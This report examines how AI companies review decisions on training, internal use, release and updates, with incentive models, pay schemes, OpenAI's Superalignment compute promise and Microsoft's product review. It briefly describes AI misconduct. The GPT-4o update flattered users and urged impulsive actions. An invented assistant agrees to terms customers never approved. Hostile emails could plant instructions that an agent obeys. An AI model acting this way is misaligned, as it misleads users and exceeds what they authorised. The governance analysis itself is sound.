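# Checks and balances in AI companies: how important decisions are reviewed, and where review fails

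## What AI companies decide and who takes part

Checks and balances in an AI company are arrangements that let people outside the team that builds a system examine that team's decisions, and sometimes approve, stop or reverse them. Most large companies have some of these arrangements. Lawyers read the contracts, auditors test the accounts, and a board of directors oversees the business and can normally replace the chief executive. Others are newer, such as safety teams that test a model before release, or ethics boards that advise or rule on the company's conduct. A system consists of a model, which is the trained program, and the software, instructions and databases around it. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

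The more AI's risk depends on choices, the more these arrangements matter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that much of the risk does. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he is also defending the building of such models. He does not say who inside a company can hold a model back.

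### Five decisions in the life of a system

AI companies make five decisions in turn: what to train, whether to use the result inside the company, whether and how to release it, what to change afterwards, and when to withdraw it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. Companies that sign the chapter promise to judge whether the risks are acceptable when they go ahead with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it.

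When companies decide what to train, they choose how a model should behave as well as its size and subject. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training. Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers with a mix of "reward signals" (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and adjust the model towards answers that score well. Setting the weight on each signal is technical work, but it also shapes the model's behaviour, including how much it flatters users.

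The company can then use the model itself before any customer does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Internal use needs its own decision because the internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and because staff may use it to help build its successor. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of such use "appears absent". A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described internal decisions as far more obscure than public releases.

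In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its model Mythos Preview as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The debate has since moved to how long a company should wait. According to Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public during the wait.

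Release is the decision outsiders notice, and it is rarely a simple yes or no. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes two options: a company may keep the model on its own servers and check who its customers are, or release a smaller version first and watch for misuse. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

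Companies continue to make decisions about a model after they release it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, each with fresh training. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so in choosing how to release a model, a company is partly deciding whether it will be able to withdraw it.

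### An invented case: the launch of an assistant

In this invented example, a company called Wren is three weeks from launching an AI assistant that reads customers' email and deals with landlords, clinics and energy suppliers for them. A rival has announced something similar. In tests, the assistant sometimes agrees to terms the customer never approved, such as a rent increase.

| Team | What it knows | What it wants | What it stands to lose |
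|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The fault occurs mostly in long exchanges; two months of retraining might cure it | To see its method in use | Credit, and computing time for its next project |
| Product | Trial customers save about three hours a week | To keep the launch date | Its yearly target, and customers to the rival |
| Safety | Which tests the assistant failed, and which ones nobody had time to run | A cap on what the assistant may agree to | Goodwill if it delays the launch over nothing; its reputation if it stays quiet and harm follows |
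| Legal | When an agreement by the assistant might bind the customer | Narrow promises and written records | Its standing, if a lawsuit comes that it failed to foresee |
| Security | A hostile email could contain instructions that the assistant obeys | Fewer permissions for the assistant | Blame for a break-in |
| Sales | Two large employers will sign only if the launch is on time | Every feature it has promised them | Both contracts, and the commission |

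Each team at Wren is careful but has only part of the information the decision requires. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) use the term "specific knowledge" for detailed information that is hard to pass from one person to another, and they write that in complex organisations it is scattered across all levels. Wren's lawyers do not know how often the fault occurs, and the safety team cannot tell from a test score what a rent clause means in law. The teams are also rewarded for different things, which gives each a reason to emphasise its own information over the rest.

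Several people with a stake in the assistant's launch take no part in the decision. A customer's landlord and a clinic's receptionist will have to answer the assistant's messages. The assistant will read private letters from a customer's sister, who never agreed to it. Some customers write in languages in which nobody has tested the assistant. The product team speaks for customers, but it knows them through people who volunteered for a trial.

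The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, counts the public among an organisation's possible stakeholders. But Schuett and colleagues observe that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most, many of whom are in historically marginalised communities. A company can also overlook a group because it did not foresee how those people would use its product. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for the company.

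### Advice, approval, veto and oversight

All six teams at Wren may have a say, and the outcome depends on what kind of say each has. An adviser gives information or an opinion, which the person deciding may disregard. An approver must agree before the decision takes effect, so the decision waits until they respond. Someone with a veto can block the decision, but it goes ahead if they don't respond. An overseer watches how others decide, often from a distance or afterwards, and steps in if the process or the result looks wrong. None of these roles includes the decision right, which is the recognised authority to make the decision.

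Companies divide decision-making roles differently. In *Who has the "D"?*, a guide to assigning these roles from the consultancy Bain, Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko give the decision to one person, who holds "the D". Others may give input, but the decision-maker does not have to follow it. People whose agreement is required can veto a proposal, but they must then offer an alternative or escalate the matter to the holder of the D, so a veto does not necessarily end the project.

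OpenAI's decision-making roles were fairly distinct in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies. A Safety Advisory Group advised on whether safeguards were sufficient, the company's leadership could approve or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the process and could reverse the result. At other companies, it was harder to tell who had the authority to decide. Meta left the decision to a leadership team whose membership was unclear, and xAI's framework contained no explicit account of how the company decided on deployment.

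A right to be consulted does not always change the outcome. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' impressions and launched the update, but later said this was the wrong call. The testers had not specifically identified the problem as sycophancy, and no pre-launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI then promised better tests and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. This brings the testers' impressions closer to a veto, although OpenAI still judges when a signal is strong enough.

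The reverse also happens: a person holds the right to decide and exercises little control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a boss learns the facts about possible projects with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks the project she prefers, worth B to her. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

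EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost to her of finding out. Take E = 0.1 and e = 0.8, figures chosen only for illustration. The boss makes her own choice in 10% of cases and accepts the subordinate's in 72% (0.9 × 0.8). In the other 18% neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. So the subordinate picks nearly nine in ten of the projects that proceed, though the boss had the right to overrule every one. Overload and urgency both make it harder for her to find out. If Wren's board approves the launch after an hour with a summary, the formal authority is the board's and most of the real authority belongs to whoever wrote the summary.

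### Independence and the three lines model

Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the results. The same people usually propose and carry out a decision, because they know the work. They argue that organisations that survive give ratification and monitoring to others when the proposers don't bear most of the financial effects of their decisions. The theory concerns investors' money, but a bad decision at an AI company can also harm people who own no shares, like Wren's landlords. A separation of duties that satisfies investors may do little for them.

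The three lines model is a common template for separating duties in this way; the IIA (2020) issued the present version and updated it in 2024. People in the first line deliver the product and manage its risks. People in the second line provide expertise on risk, and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the other arrangements work and reports to both the board and management. All three lines work at once, and one team may have duties in both of the first two. At Wren, research, product and sales are in the first line, and safety, legal and security are largely in the second. Wren has no third line. The European Commission's code has nearly the same division under other names: risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, with oversight by a board committee or another suitable independent body.

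A reviewer is independent to the extent that their pay, job, budget and information do not depend on the people under review. Second-line staff are partly independent at best. The IIA considers them "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge form part of management's own decisions. The European code has a narrower requirement, that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Internal auditors are more independent, because the board hires and fires their head, approves their plan and can meet their head without managers present. Under the code, outsiders count as "independent" only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A drawback of independence is that people far from a project tend to know less about it, and the IIA cautions that independence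 does not imply isolation.

### Four questions to put to any check

To judge what a body can do, it helps to know whether it sees the evidence, whether it acts in time, whether it can stop the decision, and whether the people it checks can remove it. A title such as "council" or "committee" reveals little about any of this.

Evidence mostly reaches reviewers through the people they review. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singles out that line. At Wren, the list of tests that nobody had time to run matters as much as the results, and it is the item a summary is most likely to omit.

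Aghion and Tirole write that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. Similarly, a review of an AI model that starts only at release can come after the company has used the model internally for months. Under the European code, companies are to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, such as at a given amount of training computation, and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

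The power to stop a decision has to cover the specific decision under review. The Future of Life Institute recorded that at OpenAI, the board's committee had this power and the Safety Advisory Group did not. A warning from the group therefore depended on the leadership or the committee to act on it.

The power to remove people is the least visible of the four. Suppose Wren's head of safety can veto a launch but reports to the head of product, who sets the safety team's budget. The head of safety may later lose the job for using the veto, so a sensible person will use it sparingly. Internal audit avoids this problem by reporting to the board, but then it matters who can remove the board.

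### What review prevents and what it costs

The case for review rests on harms that people inside the company could have caught. OpenAI's testers vaguely suspected the sycophancy problem before launch, and a rule that gave their doubts more weight might have prevented the update's release. Schuett and colleagues argue more generally that an additional layer of defence is desirable where the risks are catastrophic, even if it is uncertain how much that layer adds on its own.

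Delay is the most obvious drawback of involving more people in a decision. Bain gives the example of Wyeth, a drug company that needed to build a plant for a promising new medicine while competitors worked on the same class of drug. Its overlapping committees moved too slowly. Bain recommends few vetoes and a single decider, but it sells advice on decision-making, and the need to build a factory quickly is a poor guide to how fast a company should move on a model with unknown faults. Still, delay can harm people as well as profits. In an essay that calls for slower progress, Amodei writes about a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

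Review can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. Noise Between Stations' *A Recipe for a Decision-Making Bottleneck* quotes figures that Rogers and Blenko collected at a carmaker, where 64% of product developers and 83% of marketers said that their own group decided which features would be standard. The carmaker's new models came late. With safety, each group may instead assume that the other is responsible. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. Strict control can also reduce the information a reviewer receives. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, subordinates whose aims differ enough from their boss's may communicate less when the boss can overrule them.

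Review also blocks some things that would have been useful. During two months of retraining at Wren, people who struggle with forms go without help. The safety team's cap on what the assistant may agree to might prevent most of the harm with far less delay, which is a reason to ask anyone who uses a veto to propose an alternative.

Blenko, Mankins and Rogers suggest saving time by writing guidelines for recurring decisions and requiring approval only for those that fall outside them. It is hard to tell in advance which decisions about AI products are routine. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it beforehand. A week later, it listed several lessons, including that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

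## Incentives: pay, promotion, budgets and competition

At Wren, the company in the invented example, the product team's yearly target and the sales team's commission both depend on the launch. Neither team would have to pay a customer's higher rent. Capable, well-meaning people can make decisions that harm the company or the public when they receive much of the benefit of a launch and bear little of the harm. Incentive alignment means arranging rewards and penalties so that what benefits a decision-maker also benefits the company and the people affected.

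### A model of the launch decision

Suppose a team launches a product whenever its own gain is larger than the part of the expected harm that it bears itself. It launches if

B > s·p·H,

where B is the team's private gain (bonuses, promotions, credit), p is the chance that the product causes serious harm, H is the cost of that harm to everyone, and s is the share of the cost that falls on the team. Take B = $1 million, p = 5%, H = $400 million and s = 1%, figures chosen only for illustration. The full expected harm is $20 million. The team weighs 1% of that, or $0.2 million, against its gain of $1 million, and launches. Unless the product brings more than $20 million of benefit to everyone together, the launch does more harm than good.

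The team in this example has estimated the risk correctly and would hold back if it bore 5% of the cost. But people can lose only their jobs, savings and reputations, which here are worth at most $4 million to the team. If the harm were $4 billion and the team's maximum loss stayed the same, its expected loss would still be $0.2 million, but the expected harm would rise to $200 million. Self-interest therefore gives a team no more reason to guard against a catastrophe than against an ordinary failure.

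The same reasoning applies to the company as a whole. Suppose Wren gains $10 million from the launch and would bear a quarter of any harm through lawsuits and lost customers, an expected cost of $5 million. The launch is then good for shareholders even if it is bad for society overall. Even if a perfect pay scheme gave the product team the same interests as Wren's owners, the team would still launch.

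The model leaves out conscience, which matters a lot among people who chose to work on safety. It also assumes that everyone knows p, but the team that wants to launch often supplies the estimate. If that team persuades itself that p is 1%, the expected harm used in the decision falls to $4 million.

### Why rewards for speed draw effort away from safety

It is much harder for a company to see how carefully someone looked for faults than whether a product launched on time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when one person has both easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills tested. A footnote mentions a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave pupils the answers to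 a statewide test to improve her own rating.

In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer chooses how much to pay for each unit of measured performance. In simplified notation, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + N).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The term k is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work, and N grows with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. Suppose the measured task is launching on time and the unmeasured one is looking for faults, with B₁ = 1, k = 0.5 and N = 0. If B₂ is 1.5, the best rate for speed is 0.25. If B₂ is 2, the best rate is zero, and if B₂ is higher still, Wren would do best to penalise fast launches.

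A bonus for one task harms another when the two compete for the same hours (k is positive), but helps both when doing one makes the other easier (k is negative). At Wren, automated tests that let engineers fix faults faster might make k negative, so a reward for speed need not always damage safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for cases where the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can move effort freely between the two tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks. This assumption probably holds for many AI researchers but is less safe for a sales team that has always worked on commission.

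The evidence from real companies for this theory is indirect. In studies of electronics firms that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, difficulty in measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. This fits the theory, but choosing how to staff a sales force is very different from making a decision about an AI model.

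Their analysis suggests two ways to protect work that is hard to measure. An employer can give it to separate people who are not paid bonuses, or it can restrict what people on strong incentives may do. The first supports having a safety team on fixed salaries, and the second supports giving that team a veto. Separation works less well when the tasks overlap. Wren's engineers, for example, affect the assistant's safety with every design choice, long before the safety team tests it.

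### The reviewer's own problem

Colleagues can see the delays that safety reviewers cause, but not the accidents they prevent. Suppose a reviewer delays 100 launches, each with a 5% chance of serious harm, until engineers have fixed the fault. About 95 of the products would have done no harm anyway, and the reviewer prevents harm from the other five. Colleagues see 100 delays and no accidents, which is also what they would see if every delay had been unnecessary.

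If OpenAI had held back the GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of its testers' vague doubts, the product would have been late, and without a scandal to prove them right, the testers might well have looked overcautious. A reviewer who depends on product managers for promotion learns from such cases to object only when the evidence is overwhelming.

Reviewers can be too cautious as well as too lenient, depending on who controls their careers. A reviewer who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for useful products has a reason to block almost everything.

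A company can make averted harm a little more visible by asking reviewers to record what they expect to go wrong, then checking whether it happens in a small trial or in a rival's similar product. This works for common faults, since a trial with a few hundred users will reveal a problem that affects one in twenty of them. For a one-in-a-million disaster, the company can judge only the reviewer's reasoning.

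### Safety criteria in executive pay

Companies can make safety part of the formula for senior pay, as Microsoft did with cybersecurity. In 2023, hackers linked to China read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and the following year a US government review board found that the company could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft then announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024. He received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what the formula would have given him. His total pay still rose by more than 60%, to about $79 million, because of stock awards.

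Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a document for shareholders ahead of their annual meeting, sets out the scheme for the year to June 2025. Security accounts for 10% of Nadella's cash bonus. He would receive the amounts below if he met every target exactly.

| Part of Nadella's pay | Amount at target | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Cash bonus: financial results (70%) | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
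| Cash bonus: security (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's assessment |
| Cash bonus: product, customers and stakeholders (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's assessment |
| Cash bonus: culture (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's assessment |
| Stock award | $50 million | Revenue growth in four areas, adjusted for the return to shareholders |

Security therefore determines $750,000, or 1.25%, of the $60 million total. Growth in revenue from Azure and other cloud services, which includes AI sales, determines 35% of the stock award, or $17.5 million, about 23 times as much. The comparison somewhat understates Nadella's financial interest in security, because a serious breach could also reduce sales and the share price.

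The board scored Nadella at 140% of target on security, out of a possible 200%, which earned him $1.05 million. To justify the score, Microsoft cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, progress in protecting its identity systems, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Much of this describes effort, which is easier to count than failed attacks. Microsoft published a threshold, a target and a maximum for revenue and operating income, but only a description for security. All five top executives scored between 140% and 157% on the operational part of the bonus, which includes security.

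Nadella's pay for the year to June 2026 fell by about 6%, from $96.4 million to $90.6 million. In *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, Constantin (2026) attributed the fall to weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

Pay linked to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets offers a broader test, because many large companies have tried it. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined the companies in the S&P 100 index, about half of which used such targets. The targets usually covered a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups. Citing the multitask argument, they warned that executives might neglect everything else, leaving stakeholders worse off overall. They also found that in almost all cases outsiders could not tell whether the targets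 were demanding or just gave executives extra money. Microsoft's description of its security score is open to the same objection.

Other researchers are more positive. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) studied large US companies and found that those that adopted social and environmental pay criteria later reduced emissions and produced more green patents. Shira Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that companies that adopted such pay, across many countries, also improved their ESG performance. These results are evidence against the view that the targets are only for show. But companies choose when to adopt them, and a company that already plans to cut its emissions risks little by linking pay to the cut.

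Emissions are also an easier target than AI safety, since a company produces them every day and can count them in tonnes. Safety measures can miss rarer harms, as happened at Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people, but Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance" and gave executives safety bonuses. Its formula used the rate and potential severity of incidents, both of which had improved. An AI company that counted harmful answers per million conversations could likewise report steady progress until a disaster happened.

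### Promotion, deferred pay and clawbacks

Promotion may matter more than bonuses to staff below the top, and it tends to reward results that a manager can point to at the end of the year, such as a launch. Any harm from the launch may take 18 months to appear, by which time the people responsible may have moved to better jobs. In August 2024, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, which counts towards decisions about promotion and pay. Unlike a chief executive's bonus, this gives the engineers who write the code a personal incentive. But it also requires thousands of managers to judge careful work that they may not have seen. If they count reported faults instead, staff will report more trivial ones.

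Deferred pay can reflect problems that surface too late to affect a yearly score. Microsoft gives its top executives other than Nadella stock that they receive over four years, a quarter after about the first year and an eighth every six months after that. In July 2025, just after the end of the year in which Nadella scored 140% on security, hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The stock executives have yet to receive loses value if such events harm the company, but may not if they harm only outsiders.

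Clawbacks go further by taking back money the company has already paid. US stock exchanges have required them since 2023, but only for executives' incentive pay that proves too high after a company corrects its accounts. The rule would not apply if a company released a dangerous product and reported the sales accurately. British regulators were stricter with banks, which from 2015 had to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years.

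Companies do sometimes use this power. Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not requested. The board cancelled or reclaimed about $69 million of pay from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, but only after regulators and the press had exposed the practice, which became a scandal in 2016.

In the launch model, a clawback that offsets a private gain of $1 million would have to be $20 million if the chance of harm is 5%, and $1 billion if the chance is 0.1%. No team has $1 billion in unpaid stock, so clawbacks can discourage fairly likely harms but not rare and enormous ones. Deferred pay can also discourage people from speaking up if the company can cancel the stock of someone who criticises it.

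### Protected budgets and OpenAI's 20% promise

AI safety researchers need computing power to run experiments. If they must request it from the executives they are meant to check, those executives can slow the research without openly opposing it, by using the chips to build products instead. One remedy is a budget that executives cannot divert to other uses.

OpenAI promised something like this in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team was to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the problem 20% of the computing power the company had obtained by then, over four years. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not clearly promise the whole amount to Superalignment.

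*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that share, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reset computing budgets every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity between resets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published one notable experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

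In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind". Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. Several thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power.

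Tech Brew later summarised a magazine investigation that put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better chips for profitable work, which the company disputes.

The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. It also mattered which total the 20% was measured against. If OpenAI had, hypothetically, 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later, it could give the team 5 units a year, less than 2% of the later total, and argue that it was on schedule. Kahn's sources said that the team received far less than promised even when measured against the 2023 amount. A firmer promise would have specified the number and type of chips, the dates, and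 who could approve a reduction.

OpenAI benefited from the announcement whether or not it kept the promise. Leike described it as an effective way to retain staff.

Some people question whether a safety team should have separate resources. OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case for this seriously while acknowledging that critics had good reason for doubt. Researchers who work alongside a model's builders may learn of problems sooner and have more effect on the design, but they also compete with those builders for chips, under the same managers.

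### Charging a team for the risk it creates

A company can also charge each team for the risks of its product, much as an insurer would. In the launch model, the team already weighs $0.2 million of the $20 million expected harm. A charge of $19.8 million against its yearly results would make it weigh the rest, if its members' rewards depend on those results. The team could then launch if the product was valuable enough, or reduce the charge by making the product safer. Unlike a veto, a charge gives the team a reason to look for the cheapest improvement itself.

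Google uses a limited version of this for reliability, which its engineers described in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A service that aims to work 99.9% of the time has an "error budget" of 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime a month. While some of the budget remains, developers can release new features as fast as they like. Once they have used it up, releases stop until the service is reliable again. The rule prevents much of the arguing between developers who want speed and engineers who want stability, because both can see how many minutes remain.

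Outages are frequent, and a company can measure how long they last. For a dangerous AI model, however, the company would have to set the charge before any harm occurred, using estimates of the harm's probability (p) and size (H). Launch teams would argue for low estimates. A tenfold error in p changes the charge tenfold, and estimates for events that have never happened could easily differ by that much. A charge is therefore most useful for ordinary faults, such as wrong answers and privacy leaks, where the company has past cases to count.

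### Competition between companies

Competition makes waiting more expensive. If Wren delays its assistant by two months, it may lose two large contracts to its rival, and the product team may lose its bonuses as a result. Wren can change how it awards bonuses, but it could still lose the contracts.

Competition can lead even a company that cares about all the harm it causes to launch a harmful product. Suppose Wren gains $10 million by launching, the expected harm is $20 million, and there is an 80% chance the rival will cause the same harm if Wren holds back. By waiting, Wren prevents only 20% of the harm, worth $4 million, and gives up $10 million. Wren therefore launches, and the rival can reason the same way, although they would prevent the full $20 million in harm if both waited. This reasoning suits any company that wants to launch, and it depends on a guess about what the rival will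 do.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Leike warned its board that companies such as Google were concluding that they should deploy faster and ignore safety problems.

Competition can reward safety when customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. An employer choosing between two assistants will avoid the one that leaks its files, which helps explain why Microsoft's criteria for the security bonus include customer trust. The landlords and clinics that have to deal with Wren's assistant are not its customers, so they cannot switch to a competitor.

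OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's head of safety, made this clause his top safety demand when the company negotiated an investment from Microsoft in 2019. According to Tech Brew, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any merger with such a project.

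The waiting period Amodei now proposes would be required by law, so it would apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each could then delay its next model without falling behind the other, which neither company could achieve by changing its own bonus scheme.

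## Product review by responsible AI teams

Most AI products, such as a summary button in an email program or a chatbot on a shop's website, are too ordinary for a legal waiting period. At many large companies, a responsible AI team examines these products before launch for ways they could harm users or other people, and asks the product team to reduce the risk. Unlike a standing ethics board, the responsible AI team reviews individual products, often in large numbers. Its influence depends heavily on when it first sees a product and whether it can delay the launch.

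### From intake form to launch

Microsoft has published a lot about its review procedure, and the invented example of Wren's email assistant can illustrate each step.

The product team starts by filling out an intake form. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions, and software then sends them the requirements for the product's level of risk. People with no training in AI ethics can fill out the form, and a simple feature gets a short list of requirements. The weakness is that the product team supplies the answers. Wren's product manager might decide that an assistant that only books clinic appointments does not handle health information, and so receive fewer requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to make sure products get the right requirements.

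The next step is to sort products by risk. Employees must notify the Office of Responsible AI, a central team, of any "Sensitive Use". A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Wren's assistant would probably qualify, because a bad reply to a landlord could lead to a customer losing their home. Microsoft explains in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission that it also places specific limits on a list of restricted uses. Its *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, the 2022 edition of its internal rules, required teams to check their existing systems against both definitions at least once a year.

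The product team then writes an impact assessment, which describes what the system is for, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* begins with spaces for the names of the authors and reviewers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* asks teams to work together on the parts that need several points of view, such as intended uses, fairness, possible harms and the list of stakeholders. Wren's landlords, the clinic's receptionist and the customer's sister should all appear on that list. Microsoft has since rewritten its standard. Every product must now meet core requirements, and some must meet extra ones, for example if they act autonomously or hold emotionally sensitive conversations.

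Reviewers may then ask for changes. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, resembles Wren's assistant. Because it can act by itself, it went through a Sensitive Use review. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, and identified risks such as hostile instructions hidden in outside content. The product team ran its own tests and added safeguards. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. A similar rule would prevent most of the unwanted rent increases at Wren, but customers would lose some of the three hours a week that the assistant saves them.

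Reviewers of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, recognized that a factually correct answer can be unsafe if the user has left out something important. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. The product team designed the system to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped test it.

Safeguards can also make a product less useful. During tests of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, staff found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children that nobody had asked for. They made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. Microsoft selected all three of these examples, and it doesn't describe a serious disagreement between reviewers and the product team in any of them.

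When the two sides disagree, or a case is new, someone more senior may have to decide. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older case in which an employee submitted three proposed uses of face recognition. A "Responsible AI Champ", who guides other staff through the process, investigated the proposals with the Office of Responsible AI and looked for earlier decisions on similar cases. If there was no precedent, or the case needed more expertise, it went to a working group on Sensitive Uses. Precedents save time and make it harder to treat a favoured product leniently.

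Microsoft sometimes turns down business. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had refused to supply face recognition to a Californian police agency, which wanted it for officers' cars and body cameras. Smith now co-leads a Responsible AI Council of senior executives that holds quarterly oversight meetings. The council can change policy, but it would struggle to settle a dispute about a launch a week away.

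Checks continue after launch. In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 reports of possible problems and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600 of them. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched 90 million log entries, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault.

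From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has received since 2019. Over 30% of these cases involved agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30% were systems built for a particular customer, about a fifth of them in healthcare and life sciences. The totals show that review has expanded along with the technology, but not how often it led Microsoft to reject or change a product.

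### What ethics staff told interviewers

Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed responsible AI practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. They found that companies often chose ethics projects haphazardly, in reaction to events, and that it was unclear who was accountable for decisions.

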